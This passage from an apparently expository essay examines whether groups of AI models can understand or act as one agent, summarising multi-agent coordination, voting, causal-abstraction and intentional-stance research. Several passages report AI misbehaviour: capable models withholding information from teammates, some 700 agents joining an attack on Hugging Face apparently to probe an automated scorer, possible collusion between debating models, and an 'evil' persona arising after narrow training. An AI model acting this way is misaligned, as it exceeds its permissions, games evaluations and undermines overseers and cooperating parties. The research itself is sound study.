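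Even so, a group can reach a conclusion that *all* its members reject. Suppose the hospital adds a third premise, that nobody has already reduced the patient's dose, and each model rejects a different premise. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the software halves the dose, although every model thinks it shouldn't. If we treat the software's conclusion as the system's judgement, the system makes a judgement that none of its models makes. This is a counterexample to the simple summative account of group belief, which requires most members to share the belief. But such a judgement falls far short of understanding, because counting votes and applying "and" requires no understanding of kidneys.

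### How often a majority is right

A majority can also be right more often than any of its members. Suppose three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This gain depends on how the models' errors overlap, as the following patterns over 100 questions show.

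| How the errors fall | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (on average) | 34.3 | 44.1 | 18.9 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| All on the same questions | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Best possible pattern | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Worst possible pattern | 55 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

The models give a total of 210 correct answers in every row. A majority needs only two correct answers to a question, so a third adds nothing, and one on its own doesn't help. In the best pattern, every question that any model gets right is answered correctly by at least two models, and very few by all three. In the worst pattern, only one model is right on 45 of the questions and the other two outvote it, so the vote does worse than any single model would.

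Voting can also help with several connected questions. If each of three models is right about each of two premises 70% of the time, and all the errors are independent, one model gets both premises right 49% of the time. Majority votes on each premise get both right 61% of the time.

These gains show that a system can be more reliable than its parts, but they come from errors cancelling out. Averaging three cheap thermometers also gives a better reading than using one, and nobody thinks that the three together understand heat. Likewise, the accuracy of a vote on doses is not a reason to attribute understanding to the system unless it can also explain the dose it chose or work out how the dose should change for a different patient.

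### Riedl's guessing game

When models vote, they usually produce their answers separately. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups whose agents couldn't communicate directly but could adjust to one another over many rounds, and asked when such a group is more than a collection of individuals.

Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing or what the others picked. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose ten agents have to reach 137, and each repeatedly guesses the middle of the remaining range. They will soon all guess 13, for a total of 130, and then all guess 14, for a total of 140. To win, they have to guess differently from one another. For example, three could guess 13 while seven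 guess 14.

In the main experiment, Riedl tested 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Agents in the plain condition received only the instructions for the game. In the persona condition, each agent also played a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement theirs. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after psychologists' term for the ability to reason about other minds.

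Riedl measured coordination using mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which is the amount that knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end illustrates the special kind of information Riedl was looking for. If the lamp is on only when the switches are in different positions, the position of one switch reveals nothing about whether it is on, but the positions of both reveal everything. Information that two sources provide only jointly is called synergy. For the current guesses of two agents, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and their pair of guesses in the next round, *T*, the information divides into four parts:

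*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *T*) = unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is what either agent's guess would provide alone. A second test looks at the whole group. If *V* is the group's error in one round and *V*′ its error in the next, the test calculates

*I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ; *V*′)].

A positive result means the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even when their contributions are added up. Small samples tend to inflate such measures, so Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data.

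The three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often groups won. But stable differences between agents, such as some consistently guessing higher than others, were more common with personas and most common in the theory-of-mind condition. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only in that condition, and even there they were no more informative than the guesses of the best pair among the three.

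The evidence for synergy itself is less consistent. On the pairwise test, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and only 18% of theory-of-mind groups showed significant synergy. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and used a stricter baseline, only the theory-of-mind condition passed. On the whole-group test, about 3.5% of groups had a result below the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence from that test depends on pooling the groups. The pooled results were positive in all three conditions, but it would be rash to rank the conditions by synergy.

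Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group won. Groups did better when they had both, which Riedl interprets as combining different contributions with a shared aim. Results with other models were mixed. Groups using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, won at most 14% of their games, while groups using three more capable models won between 51% and 75%.

### Why synergy is not yet understanding

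Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, because it also arises in simple systems. The staircase lamp has it, and so does a printed table of doses, where finding the dose takes both the drug's row and the column for kidney function. Finding synergy in a system therefore doesn't show whether the system understands dosage or just looks up the answer.

Understanding also doesn't require synergy between the parts. If two pharmacists both know everything about a drug, their knowledge is redundant, but that doesn't make the pair understand the drug any less.

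Groups using Qwen3, a model from Alibaba that reasons at length before answering, showed strong evidence of synergy on both tests. But when an agent learned that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it often reread the instructions repeatedly without working out that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess after more than one re-evaluation. The synergy measures show that the agents' guesses jointly predict later guesses or errors, which isn't enough to support the claim that the group understood the game although its members were confused. To support that claim, the group would also have to cope with changes in the game, such as a rule that counted one player's number twice.

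### Groups and single agents with equal budgets

If a group of agents can understand more than its members, it might be expected to outperform a single agent. Groups often do, but they usually also use more computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave groups and single agents the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens that models use for intermediate reasoning.

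They begin with a theoretical argument. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that agents in a group write on the basis of *C*. A standard result called the data processing inequality says that

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*).

In other words, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so an ideal single agent would do at least as well as a group that worked from the messages. Real agents aren't ideal, and a hurried reader will do much better with the message "the answer is 17" than with the long problem it came from, even though the message contains no more information. The argument also assumes that the single agent can read everything, but the medicine system's language model can't read the whole library. The inequality makes it less surprising when groups fail to help, but only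 experiments can show whether a group helps.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five group designs, including debate and a chain of workers, using four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and debate, the best group design, 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best group design 42.3%. Groups did better with 100 tokens, where debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela say that this is too few for useful reasoning. Groups sometimes did better with more tokens too. With 5,000, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in a debate on the harder set and 41.9% alone, although a prompt encouraging longer analysis raised the single agent's score to 45.5%.

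Their error analysis shows how a group can lose what one of its members has found. On 1,175 questions, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent answered 389 correctly and a chain of workers using the same model answered 337. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the chain had the right answer somewhere in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer. The chain also correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, so someone who could always tell which of the two was right would have answered 461 correctly.

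When Tran and Kiela corrupted the context by either replacing 70% of its tokens with random ones or masking them, the chain of workers beat the single agent. It did not win when they deleted 70% of the tokens or added irrelevant sentences. Their tests didn't involve tools, which are a common reason for using several agents.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did include tools. They tested single agents and four group designs on six sets of tasks, such as financial analysis and repairing software, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely. On financial analysis, groups with a lead agent succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks from the video game Minecraft, groups whose agents worked independently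 succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for single agents, a relative loss of 70.0%.

The structure of the tasks helps explain the difference. A financial question divides naturally into parts, so one agent can read company filings while another reads news about regulation. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. Kim and colleagues found groups assigning one agent to research a recipe that any agent could look up instantly, and another to check an inventory they could all already see. The independent agents also had a handicap that many real ensembles don't, because the software joined their outputs without a vote.

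Kim and colleagues matched groups and single agents only on the maximum number of reasoning rounds, and by their own figures the groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. That makes the groups' poor average more striking and their success in finance harder to attribute to teamwork. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), finds that a single agent's performance is the best predictor of whether a group will help. According to the preprint, extra agents are unlikely to help when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The published version calls this threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which seems right, since the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

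These comparisons set a group against one agent that has the same information, while the original question compares a whole with its own parts, so they don't show that groups lack understanding. The medicine pair can beat both of its parts on a new drug, even if a single model that could read the entire library would do just as well as the pair. The results do undermine the inference that, because a team scored higher than one agent, collaboration must have created an understanding that no member had, since the team may only have done more computing.

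Using more capable models doesn't always make the system better either. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that two models working together do worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports tests in which models had instructions to maximise their group's total revenue and lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information that the others needed, although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives for sharing improved their results, while models that lacked the necessary skill did better with explicit instructions about what to communicate.

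## When a group of agents is predictable as one agent

Agents that influence one another, as Riedl's players did, do not necessarily share a goal as a group. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that future AI agents could form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, whose aims differ from those of their members. To find out whether a group has become one agent, we need a version of the whole-system view that includes a test a group can fail. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond propose one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). Like Dennett, they count a group as an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does, and they add a mathematical condition for when the prediction succeeds.

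### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each one's value depends on the others, sometimes partly by chance. In a simple model of the medicine system, the nurse's question determines the passage, and the question and passage together determine the dose. An intervention forces a change in one place and leaves the other rules unchanged. For example, if an engineer replaces the retrieved passage with one about a different drug, the causal model should predict the resulting dose.

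Agents complicate this because they change how they make decisions when their circumstances change. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable with a "mechanism variable", which represents the rule that sets its value. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's strategy. If a hospital starts rewarding its agents for quick answers, it changes the mechanism for rewards, and an agent that pursues rewards will change its strategy in response. A solution is a set of mechanisms that are consistent with one another. If each agent's strategy is its best response to the others' strategies, the solution is a Nash equilibrium. A model can have several solutions.

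### When one agent can stand in for a group

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. Researchers have used it to study weather patterns, human brains and epidemics, according to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). In this section, the detailed model contains a group of agents, and the simple model replaces them with a single agent.

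Comparing the models requires two translations. One of them, τ, summarises what happened in the detailed model, for instance by adding up the orders that five purchasing agents placed to give the team's total order. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the parts into an intervention on the simple model, such as turning five separate price changes into one change in the average price. Let *V* be the variables of the detailed model, *V*\* those of the simple one, and *y* an intervention on the parts. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention that ω can translate,

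*P*(τ(*V*) after *y*) = *P*(*V*\* after ω(*y*)),

where *P* is the probability distribution over outcomes. To check this, we first intervene on the parts, let the agents settle into their new strategies and summarise the result. We then translate the intervention and apply it to the single-agent model. Both routes must lead to the same distribution. If there are several solutions, both must lead to the same set of distributions. The condition also covers the case where nobody intervenes, so the single-agent model has to match the group's ordinary behaviour too.

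The description must also predict what the group does when circumstances change. Suppose the purchasing team always buys from the cheapest suppliers, so we describe it as a thrifty buyer. A thrifty buyer would leave a supplier that doubled its prices. If the team keeps ordering as before, because each agent has a fixed supplier, the description fails.

### Two agents with the same goal

A shared goal doesn't guarantee that a pair will pass. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a small game, which we can imagine as two agents choosing a format for a hospital's records. Each agent gets 2 points if both use the new format, 1 point if both use the old one, and nothing if their formats differ.

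If both agents are using the old format, neither gains by switching alone, because the score would fall from 1 to 0. The game therefore has two solutions in which each agent makes a definite choice: both use the old format, or both use the new one. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick the new format. The two-agent game and the single-agent model have different sets of solutions, so the pair isn't a collective agent.

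The outcome changes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Each then picks the new format, and the pair acts as one agent would. Whether a group counts as one agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about one another, even when their goal stays the same.

### Why a constant utility function makes anything an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a standard of rationality and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Their main standard is best response, which means choosing a strategy with the highest expected utility in every set of circumstances. If a utility function assigns 5 to every outcome, every strategy has an expected utility of 5, so every strategy is a best response and even a brick is a perfectly rational agent. Describing the brick this way produces no false predictions because the description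 is compatible with anything the brick might do.

Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such cases by calling an agent non-trivial only if its strategy differs between at least two sets of circumstances. Dennett's lectern fails this requirement because it stays put whatever happens. An ordinary thermostat also fails. It follows one rule, turning the heating on when the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. It would keep following that rule even if someone rewired it so that "on" started a cooler, whereas an agent that wanted a warm room would change the rule.

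Requiring an agent's strategy to vary doesn't exclude every empty attribution. Suppose a router changes its rule for sending out questions whenever the network is busy, with no benefit to anyone. Its strategy varies, and it still maximises a utility function that assigns 5 to everything, so it meets the definition of a non-trivial agent. Anyone who claims that a group has a goal should therefore say what the goal is and check that it would rule out some things the group could do.

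Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. They call a single-agent model of a group a *strong* abstraction if every possible intervention in the model corresponds to some intervention on the group's members. If the members never change their strategies, the model is a strong abstraction, and the summary of what the single agent observes keeps all the detail, then that agent can't be non-trivial.

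The condition about detail prevents a misleading result. Suppose a system always halves the dose of a certain drug when a patient's filtration rate is below 30, and an observer records only whether patients have "kidney disease", meaning a rate below 60. If 10% of the kidney patients on one ward and 40% on another have rates below 30, the system halves the dose for 10% of them on the first ward and 40% on the second. The system seems more cautious on the second ward, even though it follows the same rule on both.

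Jørgensen and colleagues hope that such results could help rule out collusion in debates between AI models, which only work as a safety measure if the models really oppose each other. Applying the theorem to language models requires deciding what counts as a strategy. A model with fixed weights follows one unchanging rule for turning text into text. If everything it reads counts as an observation, it never changes its strategy, and the theorem rules out non-trivial agency for any team of such models, provided the summary keeps all the text. But if a model counts as changing its strategy when a message changes how it behaves, the theorem doesn't apply. Because the result depends on which definition is used, the theorem gives little reassurance about a real team until someone has justified the choice.

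### An actor and a critic

The clearest case of two agents that are predictable as one comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses an action and the critic predicts the reward it will bring. The actor's utility is the *predicted* reward, while the critic's depends only on accuracy and falls with the square of its error. Neither is maximising the true reward, since the critic does just as well when it correctly predicts failure, and the actor's utility is the same whether or not the prediction is true.

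Suppose an actor chooses between a full and a half dose, and the system gets a reward when a doctor reports a good result. Let *s* be the probability that a given dose brings the drug in the patient's blood into the safe range. Let *r*₁ be the probability of a good report when the level is inside the range, and *r*₀ the probability when it is outside. An accurate critic predicts

*q* = *s* · *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) · *r*₀.

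Suppose that for patients with weak kidneys, the half dose reaches the safe range 80% of the time and the full dose 30%, and that *r*₁ is 0.9 and *r*₀ is 0.2. The critic predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for the half dose and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for the full dose, so the actor picks the half dose. These predictions are the true probabilities of a reward, so a single agent that wanted the reward would also pick the half dose.

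Suppose we now intervene by giving the system patients with healthy kidneys, for whom the full dose works 80% of the time and the half dose 30%. Once the critic's predictions adjust, the actor switches to the full dose, as the single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for all values of these probabilities. The single-agent model is therefore a strong abstraction of the pair, with the true reward as its utility.

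The abstraction solves a puzzle about incentives by justifying the treatment of the actor and the critic as a single agent. The pair clearly acts as though it had an incentive to influence the level of the drug in the patient's blood. Yet a standard method for analysing agents, when applied to each separately, suggests that neither has such an incentive, because the actor gets its score from the prediction and the critic only has to match what happens. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that one could view the pair as a single agent, but they didn't explain what would justify this.

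The proof covers a single decision and a critic that makes no errors. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.80 for the full dose, the actor would give it to patients with weak kidneys, and the single-agent model would be wrong. The condition also leaves out interventions on the critic, because nothing in the single-agent model corresponds to it. For example, an engineer could install a critic that gives high scores to cheap drugs, and the pair would then pursue low costs.

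### Five countries voting on pollution

Most groups won't match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close some simulated groups came. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from the country's own pollution, *q*, up to a point, and suffers from the world total, *Q*:

*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

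The values of *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. The researchers reduced the citizens' values of *a*, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out the new equilibrium with every citizen as a player.

In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form and its own values *A*, *B* and *D*. Setting the derivative of that function to zero gives the country's best choice:

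*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*) · *Q*

The researchers then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to learn ω, which translates changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. They tested it on 500 new interventions and compared its predictions with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the intervention. The errors below are average absolute errors, added up over the five countries.

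| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | It maximises its citizens' total reported utility, with payments that make honest reporting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | It takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

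The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result is mainly a check on the method. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has exactly the form assumed for the country, with *A* equal to the sum of the citizens' values of *a*, and likewise for the other parameters. Each country is therefore exactly one agent, and the small remaining error comes from fitting the model.

The result for median voting is more informative, because no such sum guarantees a match. In this simulation, the countries responded to their neighbours almost as if each had stable preferences of its own. The discursive dilemma doesn't arise here, since citizens vote on one quantity rather than several connected claims, but that alone doesn't ensure that a country will respond this way.

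Under a random dictator, a country acts like a single agent in any one vote: the citizen who was drawn. But each draw can bring in different preferences, so no fixed set of preferences predicts the country's choices across votes. The baseline here was the average outcome over many draws. Its error was also large, because no single prediction can match outcomes that vary with each draw. The network did even worse, perhaps because it had fitted chance differences in its training data.

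The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that interventions have no effect. An ordinary statistical model that predicts pollution from citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents, might reduce the error just as much, but the simulation doesn't include one. The standard that rules out Dennett's lectern requires the attribution to beat the best simple alternative, so the figures of 95.0% and 88.6% show that the single-agent description is accurate but not that it is needed. The predictor also still needs information about the citizens, because the network takes all 1,000 changes in preference as its input. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and suggest that such models could help answer questions about how one country would react if another changed its policy.

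Outside simulations, people already ascribe motives to groups of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to learn how an automated scorer worked. The investigators drew on the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, and relied heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable" to analyse this material. The motive is therefore a plausible reading of one episode, but not yet a goal that predicts what such a group would do in another.

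### How many goals fit the same behaviour

Jørgensen and colleagues test one proposed goal at a time. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs are consistent with a system's behaviour, and find that there are usually many. They imagine a theorist who knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs but knows nothing about its internals. To attribute a goal and beliefs, the theorist describes an event that counts as success and an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, which can be quite unlike the real one. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would have a higher probability of succeeding at least once in the described environment.

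Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because a theorist can always say that the system believes success is impossible. Given that belief, no behaviour would improve its chances, so whatever it does is optimal, just as any behaviour maximises a constant utility function.

A stricter test would require the system's behaviour to be the *only* optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a technical companion paper, proves that all deterministic systems pass this test and no others do. A deterministic system always responds in the same way to the same history of inputs, and for any such system, the theorist can imagine a world in which any departure from its behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A system that acts partly at random can't pass, because its chance of success is an average of the chances of the fixed behaviours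 it mixes, and at least one of those must do as well as the average.

The medicine system would therefore pass if its engineers set both models to behave deterministically, and fail if they let the language model choose at random among likely words. It would be strange if that setting determined whether the system had a goal. McGregor and colleagues think the result casts doubt on the idea that behaviour alone can distinguish agents from non-agents. They also acknowledge that their framework can't show which of two permissible attributions is better, so it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

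Behaviour may not even let us separate a system's beliefs from its desires. Imagine a system whose goal is to alert a doctor at least once. It sends a message that gets through 90% of the time, and receives no confirmation. An observer would conclude that the doctor probably knows. But if the message did get through, nothing the system does next can affect its goal, so its best course is to assume the message failed and phone the ward. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always update the attributed beliefs as if the system had not yet succeeded. We could equally explain the same behaviour by saying that the system thinks the message probably arrived but phones in case it didn't.

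That proof covers systems without limits on memory or computing power. When a system has such limits, its best behaviour may be random. A driver who wants the second exit from a motorway, but can't remember whether he has passed the first, will leave too early if he always turns off and miss both exits if he never does. His best strategy is to choose at random at each exit. McGregor and colleagues suspect that taking such limits into account will help identify the more useful attributions, but they have only begun that work.

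The two approaches are less opposed than they look, because Jørgensen and colleagues also accept that anything counts as an agent if we may choose any utility function. Their test is demanding because it requires predictions from one proposed goal to stay correct as circumstances change. For the actor and critic, the goal "it has to choose the half dose" gives correct predictions until the healthy patients arrive. A theorist could then revise the goal to "it has to choose the half dose for the first patients and the full dose for the rest".

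To prevent this, the predictor has to fix the goal, τ and ω before seeing how the group responds. The definition doesn't require this, because Jørgensen and colleagues let any further restrictions on ω depend on the context. In their simulation, however, they fitted the translation on one set of interventions and tested it on another, so the countries under a random dictator could fail.

### What a test of goals leaves out about understanding

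The actor and critic pass the test with very little understanding of dosage. They need only the critic's two predictions, 0.76 and 0.41, to choose between the two doses. Neither part has to represent the level of the drug in the blood or how that level depends on the dose.

Suppose a manufacturer announces that, in patients with weak kidneys, the full dose of its new tablet reaches the safe range 70% of the time and the half dose 20%. Someone who understood the situation could work out the new chances of a good report, 0.69 for the full dose and 0.34 for the half dose, and switch to the full dose at once. The pair can't use the announcement, because the old predictions don't show how much of each came from the drug level and how much from the doctors' reports. The pair has to try the new tablets until the critic's predictions adjust to them.

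The causal model leaves out this period because it describes only the strategies that agents settle into. Jørgensen and colleagues note that it isn't suited to analysing how agents learn. So the test correctly predicts which dose the pair will end up choosing, but not how many patients will get the wrong dose before then.

A system could also understand dosage without pursuing any goal to do with patients. For example, a reference service might accurately explain which doses are safe, which are dangerous and how both would change with a new tablet. We would predict its behavior poorly if we treated it as an agent trying to keep patients safe, because it would give the dangerous dose as readily as the safe one. Its explanations would still be good evidence that it understands dosage.

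Even a correct attribution of belief may leave out the reasoning. McGregor and colleagues point out that a person who believes a jar holds seven biscuits may not believe that the number of biscuits squared is 49, although both claims describe the same situation. Their framework can't distinguish the two beliefs, because it only requires the system to act consistently with what the theorist attributes to it. Much of dosing consists of calculations like this. If a leaflet gives 3 mg per kilogram and the patient weighs 70 kg, those two figures determine the dose of 210 mg, but someone still has to calculate it and may get it wrong.

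The equation for causal abstraction could be adapted to test for understanding. The simple model would describe how a competent pharmacist's answers depend on weight, kidney function and tablet strength, instead of describing an agent with a goal. The medicine system would pass if its answers changed in the same way under every intervention tested. A large enough table of stored answers could also pass if the evaluators changed only the patient's details, so they would also need to change the passages that the search model sends to the language model.

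## Where the system begins and ends

In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) describe a driver, Bob, who is bad at explaining what safe driving involves and bad at recognising it. But he follows the prompts from his car's safety system, and his driving record is excellent. The safety system may contain many rules for safe driving, but it can't drive without him. The paper asks who understands safe driving. It could be Bob, with the safety system as an aid, the safety system, which uses Bob to work the pedals, or the two of them together.

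All three views of composite systems require a decision about where the system begins and ends. On the whole-system view, a predictor has to decide what counts as the system before she can say what information reaches it. The component-score view requires a list of parts to score, and the organisation view requires start and end points for the process. Suppose evaluators change a passage on its way from the medicine system's search model to its language model. They have interfered with the system's internal workings if the system includes both models, but have only changed its input if the system is the language model alone.

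### Composition, verifiers and catalysts

Zhang and colleagues want an account of understanding that applies equally to people, machines and institutions, so they assume very little about what is inside a subject. Their basic notion is *composition*, the process by which a subject produces an output from a list of inputs. An input can be anything relevant, including a question, a tool or another person.

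A *verifier* is whoever assesses the understanding, and she decides which inputs are relevant to the topic. If *R* is the set of input lists she considers relevant, then the subject's understanding of the topic, in her view, is fully characterised by

*S* = all pairs (*I*, the subject's output given *I*), for *I* in *R*.

*S* is a record of behaviour, and the definition doesn't specify how good the record must be. The verifier judges that, and she may judge badly. Someone who can't tell English from French could watch a chatbot handle French and conclude that it understands English.

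A *catalyst* is anything that, when added to every list of inputs, produces a record the verifier prefers. A tidy desk can be a catalyst for office work, and so can gravity, though gravity is rarely worth mentioning. In retrieval-augmented generation, the retrieved passages are catalysts for the language model, and the program that retrieves them can also count as one.

*Subject decomposition* starts with the whole system and divides it into parts. The verifier picks one part as the "primitive subject" and treats other parts as "inner catalysts" that the subject uses. For the medicine system, she might pick the language model as the primitive subject and treat the search model and library as its inner catalysts. She can then ask how well the language model uses them and how well it would do without them, which engineers investigate by ablation.

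These definitions don't settle who understands safe driving. When Zhang and colleagues add a catalyst, they keep each original list of inputs in the record and replace only the output. So the record pairs each road situation with what the car then does, and the pairs are the same whether the subject is Bob with the safety system as his catalyst, the safety system with Bob as its catalyst, or the two as a single subject. A verifier who looks only at the record can't distinguish the three cases.

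The descriptions lead to different expectations about what would happen if someone replaced a part. Zhang and colleagues note that Bob could drive cars with other safety systems, and that the safety system could work with other drivers. Suppose Bob handles 98 out of 100 hazards with the system and 60 without it. An insurer covering this car needs to know the 98, while an employer who might put Bob in an old van without the system needs to know the 60. They can agree on all the facts about Bob and still draw the boundary in different places.

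Zhang and colleagues accept this result. They allow all these descriptions and think each is informative in different situations. They suggest that readers who want a more objective theory treat the verifier as a placeholder for some further account of knowledge, but that account would then have to define the boundary. In their own framework, the boundary depends on the verifier's purpose, but answers can still be wrong, because once the employer has chosen the van, how well Bob drives it is a matter of fact.

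The boundary also affects what counts as learning. Zhang and colleagues define a subject's learning ability as its ability to turn inputs into updates of its own inner catalysts. If a search engine improves, a student who uses it will give better answers, but she hasn't learned anything from the improvement. Similarly, when a pharmacist adds a leaflet to the medicine system's library, the system gets better without learning. If the system wrote notes after each case and used them later, it would be learning, provided the notes count as part of the system.

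### Candidates for the bearer of a mental state

Beliefs and intentions raise the same problem even for a single language model. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the things that might have these states, if language models have them at all.

The obvious candidate for the system is the *model*, meaning the network's design and its trained weights, because product names usually refer to it. The philosopher David Chalmers objects that a model in this sense is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across conversations to have one set of beliefs and desires. A *physical instance*, the hardware running the model, is at least concrete and changes. But a provider may process one message in a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

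A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Beckmann and Butlin think it is the strongest of the established candidates because a transformer stores intermediate results for every token and can use them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, predicting what follows the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had argued that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is not enough for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that these links carry much more than the transcript does, including states that work like intentions. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", it had already represented the word "rabbit" before it began the new line.

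Sometimes a provider changes models in the middle of a conversation, for example to give a hard question to a slower model. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, the series of virtual instances that carry on the same conversation in turn. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model can't use the old one's stored results and has to build its own from the transcript. If the change happened after Claude had written "His hunger", the new model might plan to end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". They conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession.

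Two other candidates for the mind are based on *personas*, stable characters that a model can adopt. Examples are the helpful assistant that developers train the model to be, and an "evil" character that appears across unrelated topics after training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts only as long as one character does within a conversation. On the model-persona view, the same character has one mind across all conversations with that model. The case for both views is that a persona has coherent values, while a single conversation may contain a helpful assistant and then something quite different.

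A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests how a persona lasts from one reply to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and edited the results it had stored while writing its earlier replies. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it, although the transcript was the same.

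Both persona views have awkward consequences. When the character changes mid-conversation, the new character keeps full access to what the old one stored, so a mind would begin with another's memories. On the model-persona view, two users could tell the same character contradictory things in separate conversations, and one mind would hold both beliefs without any connection between them. Beckmann and Butlin regard the virtual instance and the two persona views as serious contenders and don't choose between them.

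None of their candidates is a group of models working on one answer. The thread comes closest because it can include several models, but those models take turns. The argument against threads is stronger for the medicine system, because its search model and language model exchange only text and never share stored results. On this reasoning, the pair is a poor candidate for a single mind with beliefs about dosage.

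A system built from several models may be a good candidate for understanding dosage, since that doesn't obviously require a single mind. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), compares an AI system's external memory with a notebook that its owner consults reliably. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that such a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. If an AI system keeps a map in a file and uses it to find its way, van Duijn and colleagues attribute the model of the world to the system and not to the language model. The thing that holds a belief may therefore have different boundaries from the thing that understands.

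### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

A harness is the software that manages a model's context, memory, tools and repeated calls. A single model in a harness is not a composite system, but it makes a cleaner test case because the model can stay the same while the harness changes.

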